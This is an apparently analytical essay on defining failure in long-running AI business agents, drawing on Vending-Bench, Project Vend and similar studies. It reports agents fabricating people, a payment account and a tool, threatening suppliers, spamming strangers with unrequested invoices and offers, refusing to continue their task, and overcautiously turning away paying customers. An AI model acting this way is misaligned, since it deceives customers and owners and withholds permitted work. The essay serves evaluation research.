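3. Record a meltdown at the first step where H is above a level threshold and has also risen by more than a jump threshold since five steps earlier.

The jump threshold is meant to separate a sudden collapse from steady exploration. The paper gives two accounts of how the researchers set the thresholds. The methods section describes fitting them to hand-labelled pilot episodes, while the results section refers to 1,590 baseline episodes of short tasks. The level threshold came out at 1.711 bits and the jump threshold at 0.000, so any rise satisfies the jump condition.

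Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. They collected 23,392 episodes, with three attempts per task in each of two set-ups. DeepSeek V3 had the highest meltdown rate, 19% on the longest tasks, where meltdowns began at a median of step 17. MiniMax M2.5 followed with 13%, and no other model exceeded 4% at any task length.

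The trouble with this definition is clear from the values that entropy can take over five calls:

| Last five calls | Entropy in bits | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|
| one tool, five times | 0 | no |
| two tools, alternating | 0.97 | no |
| three tools, in rotation | 1.52 | no |
| four tools, one of them twice | 1.92 | yes |
| five different tools | 2.32 | yes |

An agent that repeats one call forever has zero entropy, so the measure cannot detect the simplest kind of loop. It also misses any alternation between two or three tools, and it has nothing to count when an agent like o3-mini makes no valid calls. The formula ignores inputs, so calling the same tool repeatedly with slightly different inputs also gives zero entropy, although Khanal and colleagues suggest that this is how strong models trigger the measure.

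Healthy work can look like a meltdown. A shopkeeping agent might check its balance, read its email, send an order, instruct its helper and write a note. Using five different tools in five calls gives the maximum entropy. If the agent had spent the previous five calls waiting for the next day, the jump condition would hold too, and the measure would record a meltdown when the agent resumed work.

The study could not have observed long loops because its software ended an episode if the agent made the same call three times within six steps, and it allowed only three reminders after replies without a tool call. Under those rules, o3-mini would have sent fewer than ten of its 1,300 messages.

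DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 also earned the most partial credit on the longest tasks, so Khanal and colleagues warn against treating the measure as a simple failure detector. The 19% is best read as the share of episodes in which the agent's choice of tools became more varied, not as an estimate of how often agents get permanently stuck.

### Two testable substitutes

Evaluators could replace "irrecoverable" with "stuck for at least L messages", let some of the stuck runs continue for a further stated period, and report the share that recover. In the Vending-Bench pair, one of the two runs that had been stuck for 500 messages later recovered. Only o3-mini was stuck for 1,000, and it did not recover in the roughly 300 messages that remained. Two runs are far too few to estimate a recovery rate. If evaluators follow 30 stuck runs and none recovers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the recovery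 rate is still nearly 10%. Getting that limit below 5% would take about 60 runs with no recoveries.

Evaluators must also decide how to date the failure. With the limit L set to 1,000 messages, o3-mini failed at about message 700 if the failure is dated from the start of the loop, and at about message 1,700 if it is dated from when the limit expired. The later date adds 1,000 messages of exposure, which lowers the estimated hazard. The earlier date can be assigned only in hindsight, once the limit has expired.

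This method measures how long loops last when the agent gets no help beyond what its normal environment provides, so it suits a business that nobody is monitoring.

The other fix is to intervene in a standard way, with a fixed prompt or a restart, and to count continued looping as failure. Lee and Choi tried such a prompt on a small model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, that was operating a desktop computer. After software detected a loop, the model received a written reflection on how to recover. It repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases, and 92.8% ended in failure. Without such prompts, the model failed about 65% of all tasks, though the tasks on which it got stuck were presumably harder than average.

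A result like this depends heavily on the kind of help. When Lee and Choi sampled four possible next actions from the same model during repetitive behaviour, all four differed in 47.7% of cases and matched in only 8.4%. The model could often produce an alternative that the prompt had not elicited. Yu and colleagues let a stronger model take over for two actions. On its own, a fast decision model called Jev kept opening, closing and examining a microwave in one household task and reached the 100-step limit. With two actions from the stronger model, it finished at step 34. This help raised average success across the household tasks from 78% to 99%, and success in a cooking game from 54% to 84%. Some actions in the cooking game are irreversible, so help can come too late.

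A restart needs an equally exact description, especially of what the agent remembers. Chen and colleagues took 300 points from runs of Qwen3-8B and deleted the record of the agent's latest call. The agent then repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. Clearing the history may free an agent from a bad train of thought, but it can also lead the agent to repeat what it just tried.

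An intervention test measures whether the agent responds to one particular form of help, so its results apply to businesses whose software provides that help. The results can also differ greatly from those of a time limit. If Vending-Bench's ordinary reminder were the standard prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash would have counted as failed almost immediately after message 245, but under a limit of 1,000 messages it would not have counted as failed at that point.

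## When has an agent abandoned its job?

An agent that moves on to the next day again and again may be stuck in a loop. It may also have given up, or have decided that waiting is the best thing to do. All three can leave the same entries in the log, so a study that counts abandonment as failure has to separate several kinds of behaviour:

- Announcing the end: the agent declares, in an email or a reply, that the job is over.
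- Ceasing to act: the agent stops working, or does only the minimum that keeps the run going.
- Acting on something else: the agent stays busy with matters that do nothing for the business.
- Choosing to do little: the agent judges that most of the actions open to it would lose money, and holds back.

An owner may well approve of an agent that chooses to do little, but such an agent is hard to tell apart from one that has stopped trying.

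### An agent that closed its own business

In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run in Vending-Bench, the agent announced that the business would close, worked on something else for a while, and then went silent. It had mistaken the errors about undelivered stock for a system failure, and at message 193 it emailed an "executive team" to ask for intervention. At message 245 it sent a final notice that the business was about to close, and it later gave the closing date as 15 February 2025.

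The closure existed only in emails, so the simulator kept charging the $2 daily fee. The agent concluded that someone was stealing from it. It complained of unauthorised charges at message 311, and at message 359 it addressed a report of cyber financial crime to the FBI. When it received the standard reminder to continue its mission, it refused (message 391). It wrote that the business was dead, that the FBI had all the assets, and that any further message would get the same answer.

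The later answers were much stranger. At message 411 the agent wrote a mock entry in a federal crime database, which listed $24 as stolen and $476 as "under attack". At message 430 it declared the business impossible under the laws of physics. At message 471 it wrote little more than a stage direction calling for complete silence. The run ended at message 1,076 with an empty reply.

Under a bankruptcy rule, this business would have survived to the end of the run. The lowest final net worth that Backlund and Petersson report for any Sonnet run is $476.00, the same as the agent's tally at message 411. If both figures come from this run, as seems likely, the simulator charged no further fee during the last 665 messages, because its clock had stopped when the agent stopped making tool calls.

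The date of abandonment is less clear. In the 146 messages between the closure notice and the refusal, the agent still used its tools, but to pursue its complaint. An owner who cares about the machine would probably date the failure to the notice or earlier, while a researcher who wants a date two observers would agree on might prefer the refusal.

An agent's announcement of failure is weak evidence by itself that the agent has abandoned its job. The Gemini 2.0 Flash agent that declared its business a failure later restocked the machine and made sales. Backlund and Petersson also say that a Gemini 1.5 Pro agent gave up. At message 1,729, that agent wrote that the business was on the verge of collapse, but in the same message it reported that it was still tracking inventory and trying to sell large items.

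It can be just as hard to decide whether an agent is working on something other than its job. In the second-shortest Sonnet run, the agent blamed poor sales on the machine's location, but the real cause was that the agent hadn't understood how to stock the machine. It looked up permits for a new site, tried to get a US tax number for the business and arranged meetings about other locations. A human owner might have done the same.

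These runs date from early 2025, and newer models do much better at the same kind of work. The top five models on Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard each finish a simulated year with more than $9,000 on average. However, some more recent models have abandoned their jobs in less obvious ways.

### Agents that go quiet

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of the finances of a simulated consumer lender for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash, and the run ends with a score of zero if cash drops below zero. Each month the agent can make up to 20 enquiries, such as checking the cash balance or running a forecast. It must then choose one of three actions: close the books, which produces accurate accounts; ask investors or lenders for money, which takes one to six months to arrive; or pass. The software clears the agent's conversation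 history every month, but the agent can keep notes.

Only 16% of the runs by 11 models lasted the full 132 months. GPT-5.4 survived in none of its five runs and passed in 99.1% of months. In the run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, it made nine enquiries before its first decision and worked out that growth in lending was draining the company's cash. It dropped this concern after a forecast based on default assumptions showed cash doubling within a year.

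Over the next 26 months the agent made 11 enquiries, and in 15 of those months it made none. By month 54 it was explicitly deciding that it had no need to look. In month 58 it wrote that cash was healthy at $6.3 million, but that was the previous month's figure. The company had $0.55 million left and ran out of money a month later.

This agent never announced that it was quitting. Each time it passed, it said the company had plenty of cash, so raising more would only dilute the shareholders or add needless debt. Given the balances it quoted, doing little would have been defensible. It counts as abandonment because the agent stopped checking whether its reason still held. The scoring formula deducts $5,000 per enquiry, so one check a month for all 132 months would have cost $660,000, which is small next to the $152.2 million average score of the two finance professionals who played the same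 simulation.

Those professionals also show why counting enquiries is a poor way to detect abandonment. They made only 0.2 a month, compared with 0.8 for GPT-5.4, but they closed the books in 94.3% of months and passed in only 2.3%. Qwen3.5-397B would look the most diligent of the three by this measure, with 3.9 enquiries a month, but it never closed the books. In one run it kept forecasting while its cash fell, and asked for emergency funds when it had $261,000 left, too late for the money to arrive.

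How an agent wakes up also matters. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight tasks that last for weeks, using real news, market prices and social media posts replayed in their original order. The agents worked only now and then, and the study compared three ways of deciding when. An agent could choose how long to sleep, write a small program that watched for events and woke it, or keep a schedule of jobs.

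One task was to deliver a daily news digest. In one run with the sleep tool, a Claude Haiku agent did this properly for a week and then slept for three weeks. On the final day it tried to deliver all the missing digests at once. The agent evidently still treated the job as its own, so "abandoned" may be too strong, but a reader who wanted the news each morning would have received nothing while it slept.

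On two tasks that required a web browser, agents with the sleep tool sometimes skipped whole days, and scheduled jobs gave clearly better results across the models. An abandonment rate therefore depends partly on the software that wakes the agent. Scheduling doesn't guarantee that an agent will do its job, however, since one Qwen agent woke at every scheduled time and did nothing.

### Asleep in a real business

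Agents with real money have also stopped working for long periods. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents, each built on a different model, received $300, a computer, an email address and a means of taking payments. They were told to start immediately and make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of that time. The one built on Muse slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

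Sleeping for 40 hours of a 72-hour contest is less obviously abandonment when compared with what the more active agents did. The Qwen 3.8 agent sent strangers 50 invoices, worth $12,350, for work that nobody had ordered. The Grok 4.5 agent collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and bombarded them with offers to rewrite their résumés. No agent earned anything from a customer. Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 on running the models, or $400 per agent, so keeping an agent awake cost more on average than the $300 it had been given to trade with.

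The same lab had earlier let GPT-5.6 Sol run an existing phone app business for 24 hours. According to Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent made 1,129 tool calls and spent much of the day searching for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue, so the owner's income was the same as if the agent had done nothing. Even so, this would not count as abandonment under any activity rule.

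The open instruction makes these cases hard to judge. The agents had no deadline for answering customers, and all seven businesses together had only 11 genuine visitors, so hardly anyone was waiting for an answer.

### When doing little comes first

The best case for inactivity comes from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, whose results appeared in December 2026. Three models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each thought up and ran five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, and ran for 77 hours without human help. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required delivery within 24 hours.

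All 15 businesses lost money:

| | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything. Andon Labs, as quoted by Faisal, said it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". This slightly exaggerates, because Astra set up its businesses and spent an average of $65 on advertising for each. An agent that did nothing at all would have lost no money and finished ahead of Astra.

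There is a good argument that Astra judged well, because the aim was profit and selling was unprofitable. Fable's revenue and losses imply that it spent about $1,711 to take in $698, or 41 cents for each dollar spent. Its funeral-programme business took in $338 from two sales and still made the largest loss of the 15. A human manager with these figures would be right to cut the advertising budget.

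The counterargument is that an owner who only wanted to keep the $1,000 could have left it in the bank. Astra turned away people who wanted to pay because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too literally. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and filed 21 requests for human help in an experiment that allowed none. Besides, 77 hours is a very short time to judge a new business. Ranking by profit over that period favours whoever spends least, even if spending more would have paid off in a month.

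Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different decisions. Limiting the advertising was sensible on the evidence available. Refusing willing customers was a mistake, but it looks more like a misreading of the rules than giving up on the job, since Astra asked for help 21 times and so was still trying to get something done. Overall, Astra's conduct is closer to excessive caution than to abandonment.

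Drawing on the case of the refused customers, researchers could also tell the two apart by placing an order that the agent can fill at a profit. An agent that does little because little is profitable should fill it. If the agent ignores the order, low expected profit can't be the explanation.

### Rules based on inactivity

Some simulators already have a rule that resembles a test for abandonment. Fan and colleagues end an E-Commerce Bench episode when the agent goes three turns in a row without calling a tool.

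An agent can give up without triggering this rule. Skipping to the next morning counts as a tool call, so an agent could finish the year by skipping 365 times and doing nothing else. The Claude Haiku agent that slept through three weeks of digests would not have triggered the rule either, since going to sleep is a tool call. Neither would GPT-5.4 as finance chief, if passing counts as a call.

The rule would have caught the Sonnet agent soon after its refusal, but it would also have stopped the Gemini 2.0 Flash run hundreds of messages before the agent recovered. It is a reasonable way to save money on runs that have gone silent, but the number of runs it stops is a bad estimate of how many agents abandon their jobs.

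A stricter rule could require a minimum amount of activity, but it could wrongly count efficient agents as having abandoned the job. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the E-Commerce Bench year in 432 turns, when just skipping through it one day at a time would take 365. Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628 turns. Opus 4.7 did more work in each turn, and it was the best of the 18 models at bargaining and at avoiding fraud.

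An agent's activity can also fade gradually, which leaves no obvious date of abandonment. In Vending-Bench, daily tool use fell markedly for all the main models after about 120 days, partly because fewer runs were still going by then.

### A test based on duties

A better test would look at whether the agent does the things that the job requires by the time they are due. It could work as follows:

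1. Before the run, list the duties that come with the role. Each needs a trigger, a deadline and a record that shows whether the agent did it. In E-Commerce Bench, for example, a customer's order has to ship within two days, and the software cancels it if the agent misses the deadline.
2. Exclude any duty that the agent had no means of performing, such as stocking goods that have not arrived.
3. Record abandonment when the agent misses k duties in a row, and date it from the first missed deadline.

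The number k works like a grace period. Suppose a working agent has one duty a day and misses each with probability q, independently of the others. Over n days, the expected number of false alarms is about n(1 − q)q^k. If q is 10%, two misses in a row will occur by chance about three times a year, three in a row about once in three years, and five in a row about once in 300 years. If q is 30%, five in a row will occur about once in 20 months, so a careless agent can look like one that has quit. In practice, misses tend to cluster because whatever caused one may cause the next, so there will be more false alarms than the formula predicts.

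With k set to 5, the agent that stopped sending digests after a week would count as having abandoned the job from about day 8, and an observer would know by about day 12. Any reasons it gave for sleeping would make no difference. An agent that spends its days writing to the FBI would also count as having abandoned its job, because it has not stocked the machine.

| Case | Announcement | Three turns without a tool call | Duties missed |
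|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, vending machine | message 245 | soon after message 391 | hard to tell, because the clock stops |
| GPT-5.4, finance chief | none reported | no, if passing counts as a call | from month 3, if the books must be closed every quarter |
| Claude Haiku, daily digest | none reported | no, because sleeping is a call | from about day 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, real businesses | none reported | none reported | individual orders that it could have filled |

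The Sonnet row shows that no duty can fall due while the simulated clock stands still. This problem doesn't arise in a real business, where time passes whether or not the agent acts. Designers could fix it in the simulation by moving the clock forward after a set number of messages without a tool call.

Choosing the duties is a harder problem. If the finance chief had to close the books every quarter and k were 3, GPT-5.4's long streak of passes would have counted as abandonment by month 9, 50 months before the cash ran out. But the same rule would have failed one of Qwen3.5-397B's five runs, which survived all 132 months although the agent never closed the books. A list of duties can thus include the evaluator's own opinion of how to do the job. The safest duties to list are ones that the agent's instructions state outright or that another person depends on, such as a paid order, a wage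 or a tax return.

An agent can avoid most of these duties by never taking on a customer. Evaluators could therefore add a standing duty that requires the agent, at fixed intervals, to check its balance and inbox and record what it will do next and why. An agent that has sensibly decided to wait can do this in a few calls. GPT-5.4 would have failed in the many months when it checked nothing. Qwen3.5-397B would probably have passed because it checked constantly, even though it acted too late. Passing would therefore show that an agent is still attending to the business, but not that it runs the business well.

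## Does a false belief about the business count as failure?

Several of the agents that gave up or got stuck had first been wrong about the facts. The GPT-5.4 finance chief, for example, passed in month 58 because it relied on an old cash figure. Counting the mistake itself as the failure event would date the failure earlier.

Here, an agent has a false belief when what it says or does contradicts the business's records of its stock, cash, open orders or the agent's own past decisions. This definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside a language model, and it refers to the records rather than the truth because an observer can check records. If shoplifting leaves fewer drinks in the fridge than the records show, an agent that relies on those records is wrong about the fridge but doesn't have a false belief under this definition.

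### Comparing the agent with the ledger

A simulator keeps a complete ledger, so researchers can look for contradictions as follows:

1. Collect every checkable claim in the agent's emails, notes and visible reasoning, with the date it refers to.
2. For each action, write down what would have to be true for it to make sense. An instruction to put 40 cans in the machine makes sense only if there are 40 cans in storage.
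3. Look up the ledger for that moment and record any mismatch above a set tolerance.
4. Set aside facts that the agent had no means of finding out.

The result is the date of the first visible contradiction, but the false belief arose sometime between the agent's last correct statement on the subject and its first wrong one.

A false belief goes undetected if the agent never states it or acts on it. When an agent skips to the next day, the log looks the same whether it knows that its order is in transit or has forgotten placing it. This favours agents that say little. If 1% of all claims are wrong, an agent that makes 20 checkable claims a day will make its first wrong one after about five and a half days on average, while one that makes two a day will take about 50 days. The survival studies that counted first wrong answers had a fixed set of questions, but a shop does not. Researchers could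 instead report errors per claim, or ask every agent the same few questions each day about cash, stock and orders. However, the questions might change the agent's behaviour by prompting it to check its records.

Real businesses are harder to monitor. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines that agents ran in the offices of AI and related companies. Other language models monitored the agents in real time, but they were given only a short window of messages to save money. In many cases, that was too little context to determine whether a statement was true.

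An agent can also say something false without believing it. An agent built on the model gpt-oss-20b told an Andon Labs employee that a pricing team set its prices. When the employee asked who was on the team, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had no names to give, then invented four. Another agent, built on GPT-5, described a nonexistent software tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart for it. When questioned repeatedly, it gave the tool's name and listed its inputs. Andon Labs thought this looked more like deception than error, though the conversation alone can't show which it was. The customer gets wrong information either way, but the remedy differs, because better access to the records won't help an agent that already knows it is making something up.

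### One error behind several collapses

When Vending-Bench runs went wrong, the trouble usually began when the agent tried to stock the machine before the goods had arrived. According to Backlund and Petersson, the agent treats the order confirmation email as proof that the goods have arrived once the expected delivery date comes. When its helper then reports an error, the agent makes up an explanation instead of checking again.

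The simulator sends another email when the goods are available, so the agent would normally correct its false belief within hours. The belief lasts when the agent concludes that the system is broken or the supplier is dishonest, which gives it a reason not to look again.

The Claude 3.5 Haiku agent that threatened its supplier made a closely related mistake. It checked its storage only once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had sent nothing. At message 1,460 it demanded compensation for 77 days of fees, which it correctly calculated as $154. Checking that calculation would have found nothing wrong, but comparing the agent's complaint with the storage list would have exposed the error as early as the first email it sent after the delivery.

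An agent made a similar leap in one of Andon Labs' real businesses, where it acted as chief executive over two other agents. Customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs' staff handled by hand and were slow to respond to. After just over half an hour without a reply, the agent described the payment system in its reasoning as permanently blocked. It then filled its records with practically meaningless notes and tasks about the crisis.

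Other agents were wrong about their money or the rules. A Gemini 1.5 Pro agent wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its original $500, enough to pay the daily fee for roughly four months. Researchers can catch that error immediately by checking the ledger. The Sonnet agent that closed its business kept an accurate count of its cash but misunderstood the bankruptcy rule. To catch that mistake, researchers must also compare what the agent says with its instructions.

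### The shopkeeper that invented a colleague

In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment, where employees placed requests over Slack. For a time the agent, nicknamed Claudius, told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up.

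On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, which supplied the shop's physical labour. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that Sarah didn't exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

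The episode ended after Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. It then recorded in its notes a meeting at which the security team explained that, as a joke, someone had modified it to believe it was human. That meeting never happened either. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and went back to running the shop normally. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or exactly how Claudius recovered.

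If every false belief counted as a failure, the imaginary meeting would be a new failure just as the agent's behaviour improved. The researchers had also misled Claudius by telling it that it was using email when it was using Slack, and by not telling it that its wholesaler was really Andon Labs. Errors that follow directly from such instructions shouldn't count against the agent.

The identity episode probably cost the shop less than some more ordinary mistakes. The shop's value fell most steeply after Claudius bought metal cubes, which it went on to sell for less than it had paid, having quoted prices without doing any research. Nothing it said about the cubes was as odd as its claim about the blue blazer, but the prices made sense only if the cubes had cost less than they did, so checking them against the purchase records would have caught the error.

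Anthropic later moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's December sequel, *Project Vend* (2025), lists the other changes. Claudius received a system for keeping customer records and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Its new instructions required it to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most effective changes, but it made several changes together, so the sales figures don't show how much the checks contributed.

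People could still persuade Claudius to accept unsupported claims. While staff were voting on a name for a new chief executive agent, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this, and later announced that a human employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The project's overseers had to reverse the appointment. Comparing Claudius's beliefs with the ledger would miss the first error unless someone had recorded the votes, because an unsupported claim may not contradict any evidence.

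### The manager that forgot its own policy

An agent can also lose track of its own decisions. Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a shop in San Francisco and $100,000, with instructions to make a profit. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action.

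Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning. It agreed to dismissal after a staff member told it about the earlier warnings and prompted it further. Humans at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

For most of this time, Luna may have said nothing that contradicted its records. The only visible sign was that it did not enforce the policy, and a manager who remembered the policy might also have chosen to be lenient. The recommendation of a formal warning is better evidence of a false belief, since it suggests that Luna did not know how many warnings it had already given, but it came only after Andon Labs had stepped in. A test based on duties would have detected a failure sooner if the policy had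 set a deadline for dealing with repeated lateness.

### Evidence that agents had and did not use

Luna had the relevant policy in its memory all along. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that agents often fail even when contrary evidence is available to them. The study examined failed runs by teams of agents, most of them from a public collection of 184 failed attempts to answer research questions and a few from a smaller public set that included programming tasks.

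The researchers excluded seven logs of more than 200,000 characters, so they lost some of the runs most similar to an ongoing role. They chose 20 runs to cover the range of lengths, then worked through the others in batches of similar total size until their budget ran out. The sample was therefore not random, although the runs from the larger collection matched that collection in typical length. They completed 96 runs and dropped one that turned out to have a correct answer, which left 95.

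A separate instance of Claude read each log in full and filled in a record with 38 fields, following written instructions. It had to find the earliest error that contributed to the final failure, note any earlier evidence against that error, and say what the agents did with it.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained contrary evidence before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent received the evidence but did not act on it. In 41 of those 60, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent whose job was to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated, but still reported the gyms as verified.

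The errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

These figures depend heavily on Claude's judgement. Wang and colleagues compared where Claude placed the start of the error with the decisive mistake that human labellers had marked in 88 of the runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. But they report no check of how far human readers would agree with Claude's reading of the contrary evidence, on which the 72% and 88% figures rest. The errors were also not all false beliefs. Claude classed 42% of them as wrong decisions made with adequate information, 26% as fabrications and 11% as misread or dropped observations.

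The main difficulty is that the sample contains only failures. Deciding whether ignored evidence should count as failure requires knowing how often agents ignore evidence and still succeed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs fail and that 63 of those contain ignored evidence, the same proportion as in the study. If 2% of the 900 successful runs (18 runs) also contain it, then 78% of all runs with ignored evidence fail. If 30% of the successful runs contain it, 19% fail. Wang and colleagues' data, which include no businesses, are compatible with either rate.

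### Should every false belief count?

The best reason to count false beliefs as failures is that they often lead to the other kinds of failure. The delivery-date error preceded an abandoned business in one Vending-Bench run and a loop of about 1,300 messages in another. Dating the failure from the false belief also leaves time to rescue the business. If the Haiku agent's only transactions were the ones in its complaint, it still had about $73 in cash at message 1,460 and all the goods it had paid for. Someone could have saved the business by telling the agent to check its storage.

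False beliefs also occur in runs that go well. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most profitable Vending-Bench run, the agent kept ordering new products when the machine ran low instead of restocking from its own storage, as though the storage were empty. A strict comparison of the agent's actions with the ledger would therefore count the best run of the benchmark's best model as a failure.

Many false beliefs don't last. Andon Labs reports that its agents usually apologised and corrected themselves when someone challenged a false statement. One agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, sold everything for $1 during a "happy hour", including a Tesla Cybertruck. After someone asked whether this was affordable, the agent calculated that the orders would cost about $493,000 and had brought in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

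Good and bad agents alike form false beliefs about the business, often within days, so treating any false belief as failure would do little to distinguish them. Counting every false belief would mostly measure how much an agent writes and how closely someone checks its writing.

### A narrower event

Researchers could instead count a false belief only if it meets three conditions:

- It is material: correcting it would change a decision about more than a stated sum, or about how the business treats a person.
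- It persists: the agent has received contrary evidence and still holds the belief after a stated grace period.
- The agent acts on it, or fails to do something that is due because of it.

The failure then dates from the first such action or omission after the contrary evidence arrived. The table applies the conditions to the cases above, with a grace period of two days.

| Agent and belief | Material | Persists after contrary evidence | Acted on | Counts |
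|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku: the supplier sent nothing | yes | yes | yes, with daily threats | yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: the goods are unavailable | yes | yes | yes, it stopped restocking | yes, though it later recovered |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro: the cash is nearly gone | yes | not reported | unclear | unclear |
| Claudius: customers should pay into an invented account | yes | not reported | yes | unclear |
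| Claudius: it is a person | arguably | for about a day | yes | no |
| GPT-5 agent: it has a tool for filling carts | doubtful | yes, if it was a belief | unclear | unclear |
| Claude Sonnet 4 agent: the $1 sale is good business | yes | no | yes | no |
| Luna: no policy requires further action | yes | no, it responded to the reminder | yes, by omission | no |
| GPT-5.4 finance chief: the company has $6.3 million | yes | no, it had stopped looking | yes, by omission | no |

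In both clear failures, the business could not work until the agent gave up its false belief. The Gemini agent meets the persistence condition because it had seen the delivery email before it noticed the date. Its later recovery is a reason not to treat this event as terminal.

The narrower event leaves out errors that are brief but expensive. The $1 sale would not count even if the goods had gone out before anyone questioned it. A week's revenue lost to an account that did not exist would not count either, if Claudius had corrected itself as soon as a customer complained. A study that uses this event needs a separate measure of money lost.

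The last row of the table shows a more serious gap in the rule, which gives agents an advantage if they don't check their beliefs. The finance chief does not count as having failed, because it made so few enquiries that nothing contradicted its belief. Researchers can close this gap by treating the result of any routine check as evidence that the agent has received, whether or not it made the check. They can take the list of checks from the agent's standing duties. If the list included a monthly check of the cash balance, and the grace period ended before the next decision, the finance chief would have failed in month 58, a month before the company ran out of money. Luna's case would depend on whether the list included rereading its own staff policy, which few evaluators would have thought to add before reading about Luna.

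## How far must performance fall to count as failure?

Deciding whether an agent holds a false belief takes a close reading of its messages. A performance floor takes much less. Someone states a minimum of output, profit or conduct in advance, and the agent counts as having failed when it drops below that minimum. Floors differ in what they compare the agent with:

- Absolute: a fixed number, such as zero sales or the money the business started with.
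- Relative to a baseline: what a person, another agent or a passive strategy achieved over the same period.
- Relative to the agent's own peak: a stated fall from the highest value it has reached, called a drawdown.
- Conduct: a limit on the risks the agent takes or on how it treats people, whatever it earns.

### The day the sales stop

The oldest example comes from Vending-Bench, where Backlund and Petersson recorded how long each model's machine went on selling. These are some of their averages:

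| | Days until sales stop | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | 86 | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 73% |
| Human (one run) | 67 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 13% |

The human's machine was still selling when the session ended, so the 67 days should be treated as a censored observation rather than a failure time. Anyone who reads the column as a ranking would wrongly conclude that the human failed sooner than GPT-4o mini, which stopped selling about three quarters of the way through its runs.

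The averages can also be far from the result of any single run. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within days without making a sale. If those four count as zero, the fifth must have kept selling for about 75 days to bring the average to about 15.

Even a floor of zero sales needs further rules. Every machine starts empty, so a study can check for failure only after the first sale or a set start-up period. Sales can also resume, as they did in the Gemini 2.0 Flash run that recovered. The study therefore has to say whether it dates failure from the first stretch without sales or from the last sale of the run, which nobody can identify until the run ends.

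A failure date lets researchers test explanations for the failure. Backlund and Petersson suspected that agents might decline because their memory filled up, so they compared the date each model stopped selling with the date its memory filled. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. That is decent evidence against memory as the whole explanation, but nine averages are too few to settle much, and any run still selling when it ended makes its model's average stopping date too early.

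If only zero sales count as failure, even an agent that sells one can a week passes. Current models may rarely stop selling entirely. According to Andon Labs, the top models on Vending-Bench 2 tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline.

### Starting money and other baselines

An owner might instead ask whether the business still has the money it started with. In E-Commerce Bench, three of the 18 models finished with less than their starting ¥100,000 on average: Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Plus. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus never went bankrupt. The spread of the results is small enough to imply that all 15 runs by the three models ended below ¥100,000.

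Averages hide other runs that finished below the stake. Fan and colleagues report that eight more models had some runs that finished above it and some below. Qwen3.7-Max averaged ¥165,000 and never went bankrupt, but one of its runs ended with ¥6,290. At least 26 of the 90 runs finished below the stake, compared with ten bankruptcies.

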